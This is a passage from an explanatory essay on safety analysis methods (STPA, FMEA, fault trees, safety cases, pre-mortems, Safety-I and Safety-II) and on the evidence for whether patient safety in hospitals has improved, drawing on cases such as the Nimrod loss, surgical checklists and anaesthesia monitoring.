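| **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order** | The nurse starts the pump before clearing the air from the tube. |
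| **The command stops too soon or lasts too long** | The pump keeps running after the patient's breathing has slowed. |

Finally, the team writes *scenarios* that explain why someone would do this. One scenario for the restart at the old rate involves a change of bag. The ward's usual bags contain 1 milligram of morphine per millilitre, and the pump is running at 2 millilitres an hour, so the patient gets 2 milligrams an hour. One evening the pharmacy runs out of these bags and sends correctly labelled ones containing 5 milligrams per millilitre. The nurse connects the new bag and presses "resume". The pump still delivers 2 millilitres an hour, so the patient now gets 10 milligrams an hour, five times the prescribed dose.

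The pump works perfectly, and there is no air or blockage to set off its alarms. The nurse believes the rate on the screen is still right because it was right an hour ago and the screen doesn't show the strength of the solution. The team can turn this scenario into a requirement that the pump must not resume after a bag change until the nurse has confirmed the strength.

This comes close to what Flach meant by safety management, because the new screen shows the nurse a limit at the moment she could cross it. But a good FMEA team could have found the same problem by listing "nurse keeps the old setting" as a failure of the bag-changing step. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, argues that older methods may overlook unsafe interactions because they treat an accident as a linear chain of events. Researchers can test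 this claim about what analysts are likely to notice. For example, the antibiotic teams overlooked missed doses, which the first row of the table would have prompted them to consider.

### Does STPA find more?

Most of the evidence that STPA finds hazards before anything has failed comes from people who teach or use it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). John Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. About 20 experts took part, from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The report also summarises earlier comparisons, which differ in whether the analysts already knew what had gone wrong.

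| Comparison | Who ran it | What the analysts knew |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators' experts apply STPA to systems that had already gone through standard analysis** | Thomas and Van Houdt | They learned of the problems in service only after their analysis. |
| **Separate teams apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a cooling system (2020)** | Thomas | None of them knew about the real accidents. |
| **STPA on an aircraft engine control system (2014)** | Rolls-Royce | The later engine shutdowns had not happened yet. |
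| **Experts judge whether STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's flaws more reliably** | Thomas and Van Houdt | The two fatal crashes and their causes were public. |

Most of the experts answered yes to the question about the 737 MAX. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what the flaw was when they judged how easy it would have been to find, and Fischhoff's students were bad at that kind of task. The organisers also put the question to some experts who had missed part of the discussion of the crashes.

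The other exercise with the regulators' experts avoided that problem by hiding the accidents from them. Using STPA, they found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked. But the report doesn't give the number of flaws they missed or the number of false warnings. Other teams had also already analysed these systems, and a second team using FMEA would probably have found something new too, as Shebl's did.

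The cooling-system comparison addresses that objection by assigning each method to a separate team. Only the STPA team found the design flaws that later led to catastrophic events. These flaws included unsafe automation and wrong assumptions about what operators would do, which STPA should be good at finding. A fairer comparison would also include accidents that began with a worn bearing or a broken wire, where FMEA might do as well or better.

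The engine study is harder to dismiss. The control system had passed the usual reviews and flown for two years when analysts using STPA found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, and the design had to change. Later, both engines shut down on each of two aircraft whose control systems had similar functions but had been approved without STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the shutdowns happened "in exactly the way" the earlier analysis had predicted. A long list of predictions may seem to match an accident more closely than it does, but the analysts had at least written theirs before the shutdowns.

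Thomas and Van Houdt's table of 60 published evaluations and uses lists no hazard that an older method found and STPA missed, though it would be surprising if there were none. Thomas and Van Houdt also say that STPA has limited success without proper training and an experienced facilitator. This is plausible, but it also lets defenders blame any poor result on the people who did the analysis. A better test would be for researchers with no stake in STPA to give several trained teams the same new system and count the overlap in the hazards they find, as Shebl and colleagues did for FMEA.

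STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. It can show how a patient might get five times the intended dose of morphine, but not whether to expect this every month or every century. So far, aviation has mostly used it alongside the older methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents a document on using STPA with the standard safety assessment of civil aircraft.

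### Putting numbers on an accident

In quantitative risk assessment, analysts try to estimate how often an accident will happen, usually with two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An *event tree* starts from something going wrong and works forwards through the safeguards, branching according to whether each one works or fails.

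Suppose that twice a year nurses on a ward leave a pump on its old setting after the drug strength changes, and three times a year they mistype a rate. Either mistake gives a wrong setting, so the fault tree joins them with an "or" and the analyst adds their frequencies to get five wrong settings a year. A wrong setting reaches the patient only if the second nurse's check also fails, which happens one time in five. The tree joins the wrong setting and the failed check with an "and", and the analyst multiplies 5 by 1/5 to get one wrong setting reaching a patient each year.

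In the event tree, the patient's breathing monitor then brings help nine times in ten. When it doesn't, a nurse on her rounds notices in time in three cases out of four. The patient is seriously harmed only if both safeguards fail, so the expected frequency of serious harm is 1 × 1/10 × 1/4 per year, or once in 40 years.

The hospital can now compare remedies. A pump that makes nurses confirm the drug's strength would remove two of the five wrong settings and so cut the risk by 40%. Halving the monitor's failures would cut it by 50%.

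But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a shortage of nurses can weaken both. In the worst case, the rounds never help when the monitor fails, and the harm occurs once every 10 years instead of once every 40.

The rates are also hard to estimate. If a device has worked *n* times without failing, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a new monitor fails less than once in 10,000 alarms, the hospital would need about 30,000 alarms without a failure. Human error is even harder to quantify because it depends so much on the situation. One expert in Thomas and Van Houdt's project called a number for human performance "misleading" for that reason.

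A cause that nobody thought of isn't on the tree, so it adds nothing to the total. If the analysts had not known that the pharmacy sometimes changes the strength of its bags, the ward would have looked safer. Quantitative analysts can reply that their numbers are for comparing designs, and that they can give ranges and revise them as data come in. This reply works for many comparisons, since both designs often share the same uncertain numbers. It works less well when a regulator has to decide whether a new plant is safe enough to open.

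### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its *claim* might be "this pump is acceptably safe for giving morphine to adults on a surgical ward". The *argument* divides the claim into parts, for instance by explaining what controls each hazard. The *evidence* supports those parts and may include an FMEA, a fault tree, test results and a record of past incidents. A critic can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that the strength of the solution never changes.

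But someone who already believes the claim can easily collect only the evidence that supports it. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes how BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

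Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Review, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, including the fire risk from a hot-air duct and the danger from the in-flight refuelling equipment. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which had turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise.

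A long record like this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the same 3/*n* rule, 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind would still be compatible with a true rate of one every ten years. The aircraft had also changed during that time. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the Review traced the loss to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have been a warning.

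Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He already knew where the danger was, so he may have overestimated how easy it was to see. Still, the flaws had been in the aircraft for at least 17 years, and an analyst didn't need to predict anything to find them.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other weaknesses of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. The Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably to make their writers look for danger rather than reassurance. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the UK's Military Aviation Authority (UK MAA, 2014).

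Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a British rail disaster, as saying that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". That is true, but it does little to help a regulator tell a good safety case from a bad one before an accident. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent reviewer, so adding one doesn't guarantee that a bad case will be caught. The reviewer would need to be told to look for flaws in the safety case's argument, and would need enough time and access to the aircraft to find them.

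### Assuming that the plan has already failed

A pre-mortem is a quick way to get a team to criticize its own plan. Before the hospital starts using the new pump, someone tells the staff to imagine that a year has passed and the pump has killed a patient. Working alone, each person writes down how it happened, and then the group compares answers. A nurse who would hesitate to call the plan unsafe can point out a weakness without seeming disloyal, because she is only doing the exercise.

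The method uses the habit of mind behind hindsight bias. Once people accept that something happened, they readily find reasons for it. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people asked to explain events gave more reasons for those they were told to treat as certain than for those they were told to treat as merely possible. It mattered little whether the event was in the past or the future, so the useful instruction seems to be "this has happened" rather than "look back".

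More reasons are not necessarily better ones. The experiment studied how people explain events, not whether teams predict real accidents. A pre-mortem could also make an unlikely failure seem more probable than it is, since a vivid explanation makes an outcome easier to believe. A hospital can guard against this by checking the answers. If several nurses write that the pharmacy changed the drug's strength, someone can ask the pharmacy how often that happens.

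### What foresight takes from the past

All these methods depend on past events. The failure rates in a fault tree come from earlier failures. FMEA teams score how often a failure happens based on what they have seen, and people in a pre-mortem base their stories on things that have happened to them or their colleagues. STPA depends on the past least, because its four kinds of unsafe command apply to any system, even one that has never had an accident. But to write a realistic scenario, the team still has to know that pharmacies run out of stock and that tired nurses press "resume".

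Foresight therefore can't simply replace hindsight. The hospital teams in Shebl's study missed the omitted doses recorded in their own hospitals' incident reports, and those in Potts's study missed the communication problem that earlier investigations of the same service had found. In both cases the information existed, but the method didn't require anyone to look at it.

Incident reports miss some risks too. Potts and colleagues cite research in which prospective and retrospective methods identified different risks. A paper in *Enhancing Safety* (2018), a collection from ESReDA, a European association for safety and reliability data, argues that combining prediction with retrospection works better than either alone.

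A team that reads the incident reports before listing hazards may think mainly about the accidents in them. If it makes the list first, it can use the reports to test the list. Every reported incident missing from the list is a failure the team could have foreseen but didn't, and it shows where to look for others.

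## Should we study what goes right instead?

Root cause analysis and hazard analysis both start from accidents, whether actual or possible. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel thinks both leave out most of the available evidence. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, people complete it the other 9,999 times, and almost nobody investigates how. Hollnagel uses the term *Safety-I* for the usual aim of having as few things as possible go wrong. He wants organisations to add *Safety-II*, the aim of having as many things as possible go right.

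In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue for studying what goes right in hospitals. They think patient safety has improved so slowly partly because hospitals borrowed their safety methods from the industries of the 1970s, which used simpler systems that an analyst could take apart and check piece by piece.

### The same habits help and harm

Hollnagel and his colleagues distinguish *work as imagined*, what managers and procedure writers believe happens, from *work as done*. The two differ because no procedure fits every patient or every situation, such as a shortage or a busy evening. A doctor who read and applied a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat patients. Staff therefore adapt their work to the conditions, usually successfully.

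Sometimes the same adjustment causes harm. The nurse presses "resume" after changing a bag of morphine, as she has on every earlier evening, but this time it is dangerous because the pharmacy has sent a stronger solution. An investigator will find nothing that she did differently that evening.

Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that an investigator should first find out how a task normally succeeds and then ask which combination of ordinary variations made it fail. Some of these variations leave no trace, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments over resources that day. Nobody can remove such a cause afterwards, but a hospital may be able to change the conditions that let it contribute to the failure.

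This advice also helps with hindsight bias, because it supplies the uneventful cases that an investigator needs for comparison when an accident happens.

But some accidents are simpler than the morphine overdose. A pump valve that sticks open is broken, and knowing how nurses adapt to busy evenings won't explain why. Hollnagel and colleagues agree that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, and they want to combine the two approaches. They also say that the familiar methods fail in a growing number of cases, but they give no count.

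### Four abilities

Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when conditions change. A resilient organisation can adjust before, during and after a disturbance. Hollnagel divides this into four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating.

An emergency department needs all four abilities to handle icy weather. One icy evening, staff respond by opening extra treatment bays as patients with broken wrists arrive. Someone monitors the waiting time and the number of free beds for early signs of trouble. Afterwards the staff learn by discussing the evening, even if it went smoothly. Next time they anticipate the rush by reading the weather forecast and calling in another nurse.

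How much people can do also depends on their equipment. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident. The operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the plant's designers had put essential electrical equipment in the basement, where the tsunami flooded it. Without power, the operators lost both their instruments and the means to act. Leveson says people can adapt only if designers have given them timely information about the danger and some way to intervene.

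### Performance and its limits

Flach's safety manager also tries to anticipate trouble, but studies the limits on what people can safely do, whereas Hollnagel studies what people actually do.

In gallbladder surgery, a researcher following Hollnagel would watch operations that end without a bile duct injury, to see when surgeons slow down, look from another angle or ask a colleague. Flach's manager would study the anatomy and the camera's view of it. The first approach could miss that a surgeon who always finishes safely is working a millimetre from the duct without knowing it, and the second doesn't show how good surgeons keep their distance.

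The labels also divide the field differently from Flach's. Hollnagel and colleagues put Rasmussen and Svedung's AcciMap on the Safety-I side because it works backwards from an accident, but Flach cited the same book by Rasmussen and Svedung as his model of safety management.

Hollnagel and colleagues write that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". They mean rules that force everyone to work in the same way, so they are not rejecting Flach's constraints, which are limits that exist whether or not anyone writes a rule. Showing a surgeon where the duct lies, for example, leaves the surgeon free to adapt.

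The sentence is too strong even when applied only to imposed constraints. The vincristine minibag constrains normal work and makes it safer. Leveson gives the example of the locked cockpit door, which has its own dangers but keeps attackers out. The warning applies much better to a health system with 2,000 policies than to the minibag.

### Was safety ever purely reactive?

Leveson edited a book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods in 2006, but she now rejects Safety-II. Her alternative, which she calls Safety-III, builds on the same theory as STPA, so she is defending a rival method as well as criticising Safety-II.

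Leveson first disputes Hollnagel's description of Safety-I as reactive. She says that purely reactive safety has never been the prevailing practice in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection. Engineers have looked for hazards in their designs for at least a century, and accident investigation is usually a small part of their work.

The white paper contains a partial reply. Its Safety-I includes responding to a risk that someone has judged unacceptable, even if no accident has happened, so it covers ordinary hazard analysis. This broader definition is a fairer description of what engineers do, but it makes "reactive" a misleading name for Safety-I.

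Hollnagel's description fits hospital safety departments better than aircraft design. He and his colleagues point out that regulators require detailed reports on accidents but not on work that goes well. Leveson herself says that hospitals use few formal prevention methods.

### What counts as going right?

Leveson also objects that "goes right" has no clear meaning. A chemical plant may meet its daily quota while leaking toxic chemicals, so one thing goes right as another goes wrong. Raising production can increase both the output and the leaks. Cutting staff to increase profit could also count as going right, though it is more likely to reduce safety than improve it.

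Hollnagel and colleagues narrow the term to "intended and acceptable outcomes", which excludes a poisoned neighbourhood, and they want as many of these outcomes as possible. But their number can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and harms 1% of them, so 9,900 cases go right. The next year it treats 11,000 patients without hiring more staff and harms 2%. Now 10,780 cases go right, but the number of harmed patients has risen from 100 to 220.

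A defender could instead count the share of cases that go right. Its fall from 99% to 98% gives the correct warning, but this share is just 100% minus the share that go wrong, so it adds no information to Safety-I's measure.

This undermines one advantage that Hollnagel and colleagues claim. They say a perfectly safe Safety-I organisation would have nothing to measure, whereas counting successes lets managers show their efforts have worked. In the hospital with 10,000 patients, halving the harm would raise the number of successes from 9,900 to 9,950, an increase of half a percent, which is easy to overlook.

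Leveson's objection therefore succeeds against Safety-II as a definition of safety. It is much weaker against the advice to observe ordinary work, because a hospital can follow that advice and still count harmed patients.

### Can success mislead?

Leveson thinks most major accidents follow from the overconfidence that success brings. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how operators worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose. Each earlier treatment showed only that the dangerous conditions had not yet arisen. Similarly, the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying misled the people who wrote its safety case.

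Hollnagel and colleagues anticipate some of this. They tell readers to stay alert to possible failure and to guard against optimism and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's view. They also ask people to study how work succeeds, which is different from trusting it because it has succeeded. They warn that routines that work today may not work tomorrow.

This reply answers the charge that they encourage complacency, but in practice an observer may still not recognize which changes are dangerous. Someone watching the Therac-25 operators might have noticed that their habits had changed but, without knowing about the flaw in the machine, would have had no reason to think the new habits dangerous. Rasmussen's boundaries, which people can cross without noticing, raise the same problem.

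One of Leveson's cases supports both sides. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. She had never given the drug in similar cases, and the omission had never mattered, but this new kind of operation required it. Nobody told her, the usual handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. Everyone thought someone else was giving the drug. The same thing happened three times before investigators examined it with Leveson's methods.

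Leveson says she can't tell what Hollnagel means by his claim that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome. Her own case illustrates the claim, since the nurse did what she had always done. But a study of the earlier operations would have found that leaving the drug out was harmless, which was true at the time. To prevent the accident, someone also had to ask what the new operation would require.

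Leveson complains that writers on Safety-II offer no way to anticipate such things. The white paper names one, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst lists the functions a system depends on, describes how each can vary, and looks for variations that could reinforce one another. In the surgical case, the handover and the choice of operation would be two of these functions. The white paper doesn't report any test of whether analysts using FRAM find hazards that others miss.

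The white paper's advice to choose events by frequency rather than severity is riskier. Small, frequent problems are easier to understand, and together they may do more harm than a rare disaster. But a hospital that followed this advice strictly would never study accidental spinal injections of vincristine, which have never happened at most hospitals.

### Learning from success and from failure

Leveson supports her case by quoting the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who wrote that "all learning ultimately derives from mistakes". Researchers have tested versions of this claim with records of rocket launches and heart operations.

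Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) and concluded that organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they used more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, to estimate how the chance of another failure depended on an organisation's earlier launches. They estimated that organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures a year later, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. These percentages describe how quickly past launches stopped predicting later results, as the study did not test anyone's knowledge.

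In 2002 the space shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch and came home safely, and NASA investigated very little. After foam led to the loss of *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003, a commission went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. The *Atlantis* launch had already shown the same hazard. Hollnagel could cite this example because NASA neglected a mission that went right, and Leveson could cite it because that mission's success made the hazard look harmless.

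Surgeons seem to learn differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years as they took up a new kind of bypass operation, performed on the beating heart. They analysed 6,516 operations, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and adjusted for differences between patients, surgeons, hospitals and dates. The table converts their main estimates into changes in the odds that the next patient dies.

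| One more past operation of this kind | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| **The surgeon's own patient survived** | 0.7% lower |
| **The surgeon's own patient died** | 19% higher |
| **A colleague's patient survived** | No clear change |
| **A colleague's patient died** | 3.5% lower |

On these figures, a surgeon would need about 24 successes to make up for one death. KC and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people assign blame. A surgeon may blame his own patient's death on bad luck or on how sick the patient was, and so not look for anything to change. When a colleague's patient dies, he is more likely to think the colleague made a mistake and to avoid repeating it.

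KC and colleagues didn't ask the surgeons what they thought, so this explanation remains a guess. Some surgeons may also have taken on sicker patients over time without the records showing it. The result for colleagues' deaths is weaker than the others, since chance alone would produce one at least that strong 5% to 10% of the time. The study also found that surgeons learned more from their own failures as their successes accumulated, perhaps because they then knew enough to see what had gone wrong.

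### A flaw in the usual test

Both studies counted each person's or organisation's past successes and failures and used the two totals to predict the next result. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method can find learning where there is none. The researchers generated outcomes at random, with a 1% chance of failure each time, so past outcomes could not affect later ones. In the usual analysis, past failures still appeared to make later failures less likely.

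This happens because, after a failure, the failure total stays fixed while the success total rises with each good result. The next failure ends the run, so it always comes when the run's success total is highest. The analysis therefore makes successes look harmful and, to compensate, makes failures look helpful. With running totals like these, the usual tests of statistical significance also report effects far too often.

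This flaw would push results in the direction Madsen and Desai found, so their result needs caution, though it could be right. The surgeons' results for their own patients go the opposite way, so the bias in the counts can't easily explain them. The faulty significance tests could still make them look more certain than they are.

The researchers then used data on American liver transplants. With the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to match. The researchers also used a better method, which looked at the next patient at the same hospital after one had died within a day of a transplant. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.7 percentage points higher than the normal risk of about 1.1%. This increase is no sign of learning, and the hospital may have been going through a bad period.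 The method would also miss lessons that take months of investigation to reach.

None of these studies tests Safety-II directly. A surgeon can complete many successful operations without anyone studying how he did them. Hollnagel and colleagues want organisations to study successful work deliberately, but their white paper gives no figures on whether hospitals that tried this harmed fewer patients. A useful trial would randomly assign some wards to study their ordinary work and change it based on what they learn, then compare harm in those wards with harm in the others. The researchers would need to count harm using patients' records, because staff who spend more time discussing their work may also report more incidents, or feel that it is safer when it isn't.

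## Has foresight made patients safer?

Schiff and Shojania (2021), in *Looking back on the history of patient safety*, trace modern patient safety efforts to the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical error caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals. Since then, hospitals have investigated past incidents and tried to prevent future ones at the same time. Overall trends therefore can't separate the effects of Flach's two strategies, but they can show whether fewer patients are being harmed.

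### Is harm in hospitals falling?

Landrigan and colleagues had nurses and doctors review a random sample of records from ten hospitals in North Carolina (*Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care*, 2010). The US health department's office of inspector general did a similar study of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The office counted those harmed in hospital in October 2008 (ACP Hospitalist, *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm*, 2022) and again in October 2018 (HHS OIG, *Adverse Events in Hospitals*). A much larger study in *JAMA*, summarised by the trade news site Healthcare Dive, used records from 3,156 American hospitals.

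*Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and *Hospital harm is everyone’s concern*, from Healthcare Excellence Canada, give more recent official figures.

| Patients and period | What counted as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **North Carolina, 2002–2007** (Landrigan and colleagues) | Any harm from care that reviewers found in the record | About 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant change |
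| **Medicare, October 2008 and October 2018** (ACP Hospitalist, HHS OIG) | Any harm from care that reviewers found in the record | 27% of patients, then 25% |
| **US hospitals, 2010–2019** (Healthcare Dive) | A fixed list of adverse events | Heart attack patients: from 218 to 139 events per 1,000 discharges |
| **Medicare, 2021–2023** (AHRQ) | More than 40 types of adverse event | From 83.1 to 59.4 events per 1,000 discharges |
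| **Canada outside Quebec, 2014–2025** (Healthcare Excellence Canada) | Potentially preventable harm in 31 groups, from administrative data | About 5.4 harmful stays per 100 until 2020, then 6 |

The North Carolina result does not rule out a real improvement. The best estimate was that harm fell by 1% a year, but the data were compatible with anything from a 6% annual fall to a 4% annual rise. A fall of 6% a year would cut harm by more than a quarter in five years. Reviewers from outside the hospitals also found that preventable harm fell by about 8% a year, though this trend was just short of statistical significance.

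The *JAMA* study is the best evidence of progress because it is large and covers a decade. Adverse events fell by 31 to 39% among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. Among all other patients, the rate stayed at 70 per 1,000 discharges from 2012 to 2019, though it fell somewhat when adjusted for changes in patients and hospitals. Critics in the same issue objected that none of the rates had halved, and that the study counted drug reactions only for digoxin (a heart drug), diabetes drugs and blood thinners.

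This improvement may be compatible with the inspector general's nearly flat figures, because hospitals can get much better at preventing listed events while most other harm continues. Medicare, for example, cuts payments to hospitals that do badly on certain complications, but ACP Hospitalist reports that only 5% of the harm events in the 2018 review were on that programme's list.

The fall since 2021 may have little to do with safety programmes and may instead reflect hospitals returning to normal as the pandemic eased. According to AONL's *COVID-19 surges linked to greater risks for all hospitalized patients*, the same monitoring system recorded 59 adverse events per 1,000 admissions in weeks with few COVID-19 patients and 97 in weeks with many. The rate for 2023 was 59.4, close to the lower figure. AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)* explains that the agency replaced its monitoring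 system in 2020, so analysts can't join the recent figures to the earlier *JAMA* series.

Canada's figures show no improvement. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) puts the latest count at about 153,000 harmful stays out of 2.6 million.

### Why the rates can't simply be compared

In 1991 the Harvard Medical Practice Study found 3.7 adverse events per 100 admissions, according to MDedge's *Adverse events reported in one-quarter of inpatient admissions*. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found 978 adverse events, or about 35 per 100. Hospitals are very unlikely to have become nine times as dangerous between the two studies.

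The Harvard researchers counted only injuries that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Bates and colleagues also counted milder harm and rated only about a third of their events as serious. Their nurses looked for triggers, such as an abnormal blood test, that often accompany an adverse event. This method finds more harm than a general reading of the record, but using it doesn't by itself make studies comparable. PSNet lists three American studies that used the same trigger tool and found 49, 36 and 25 harms per 100 admissions.

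Estimates of preventable harm vary just as much. Bates and colleagues judged 23% of adverse events preventable, while the inspector general's reviewers judged nearly half preventable. The reviewers knew in every case that the patient had been harmed, and the inspector general's report acknowledges that looking back may have led them to overstate preventability. Hindsight bias therefore affects how progress is measured as well as how incidents are investigated.

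Death certificates are no better a measure of patient safety. AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (2022) describes a study in which deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, whereas adverse events fell in the *JAMA* study. Doctors may have become more willing to record adverse events as causes of death, or the two studies may have captured different kinds of harm.

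Some kinds of harm probably became less common in American hospitals during the 2010s, but there is no good evidence of a general fall across health systems. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* adds that it is hard to tell from long-term trends what any particular safety measure contributed. Researchers have to study the measures themselves to find that out.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

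Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, any allergies and the count of instruments. Many of the items are based on past accidents, but the team uses the list before anything has gone wrong.

In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths and complications fell significantly. The study had no comparison hospitals. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a project that gave staff training and attention, which may have helped as much as the checklist.

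David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in deaths or complications after hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists, whose use the province required them to report publicly. Ontario's patients were already at lower risk than patients in some of the eight hospitals in the earlier World Health Organization study, so there was less harm to prevent. A team under pressure to report compliance can also complete the checklist without anyone listening.

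A trial in two Norwegian hospitals came closer to isolating the effect. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order and compared specialties that had it with those still waiting. Complications fell, but deaths did not clearly fall.

The surgeon Lucian Leape, a leader of the patient safety movement, thinks the checklist fell short when it spread to hospitals less committed to the teamwork behind it. Schiff and Shojania report his view and conclude that evidence of significant and lasting success is limited. Leape's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to excuse any failure unless researchers measure teamwork before they know the results. Whether or not he is right, the Ontario study is more relevant to a hospital manager, who would want to know what happens when an ordinary hospital adopts the checklist.

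### Infections that fell before the programme arrived

A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. In the early 2000s, Peter Pronovost and colleagues persuaded intensive care units across Michigan to adopt a few precautions. Doctors were to wash their hands, cover the patient with a sterile drape, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines the patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Bloodstream infections fell steeply and stayed low, but the study had no comparison group.

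Units joined England's successor programme, Matching Michigan, at different times. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections fell substantially. However, infections were also falling in units that had not yet joined, and the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. They concluded that the programme was probably part of a wider trend. English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections.

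Comparing units that have joined the programme with units still waiting to join can greatly reduce the estimate of its benefit. Suppose infections fall from 4 to 2 per 1,000 days of use in units that have joined, and from 4 to 2.5 in units that are waiting. A before-and-after study would estimate that the programme prevents 2 infections per 1,000 days, but the comparison with waiting units would reduce that estimate to 0.5. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because units that know they will join soon can start making changes early, in which case the programme is partly responsible for their improvement too.

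The precautions are still a sensible way to prevent infection, because they keep bacteria away from the line. Matching Michigan tested whether a special programme adds much where hospitals are already adopting them. Infections may have fallen more steeply in Michigan because hospitals there had a greater need for such a programme.

Other measures that act before harm have had modest results. A computer can warn a doctor about a dangerous dose as she prescribes it, which is as close as most hospitals come to making a limit visible. But Schiff and Shojania report that these systems give so many unhelpful warnings that doctors sometimes override nearly all of them, and that the systems still miss many important errors. Checking each patient's drug list at admission and discharge has slightly reduced errors but has not clearly reduced harm.

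### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthesia is the success story safety experts cite most often, and its improvement began with hindsight. In the 1970s the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues in Boston interviewed anaesthetists about mistakes and near misses, which included disconnected breathing tubes, mixed-up syringes and gas controls turned the wrong way. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed claims, which are insurers' files on settled lawsuits. Many of the worst injuries in these files had happened because the patient was not getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time.

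Most of the remedies constrained how anaesthetists worked. In the mid-1980s, Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients, and the national society soon followed. Anaesthetists came to rely on the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and quickly shows when a breathing tube is in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Manufacturers also changed the equipment, for example by adding hose fittings that connect only to the right gas and controls that prevent a mixture with too little oxygen.

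Anaesthesia therefore supports neither of Flach's camps alone. Investigators found the hazard by studying past injuries. The monitors then showed anaesthetists the limit while they could still act, and the fittings removed a cause altogether.

The number of lives this saved is much harder to estimate. Deaths from anaesthesia had been falling for decades before the monitoring standards, as drugs, training and equipment improved. Frederick Cheney and colleagues (2006) found that the share of closed claims involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since the 1970s, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Claims are an imperfect measure because they depend on who sues and exclude uneventful operations.

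Safety managers want limits to be visible, and a pulse oximeter shows when a patient's oxygen is low. Jakob Moller and colleagues (1993) tested pulse oximetry in a large randomised trial in Denmark. Anaesthetists with an oximeter noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths overall.

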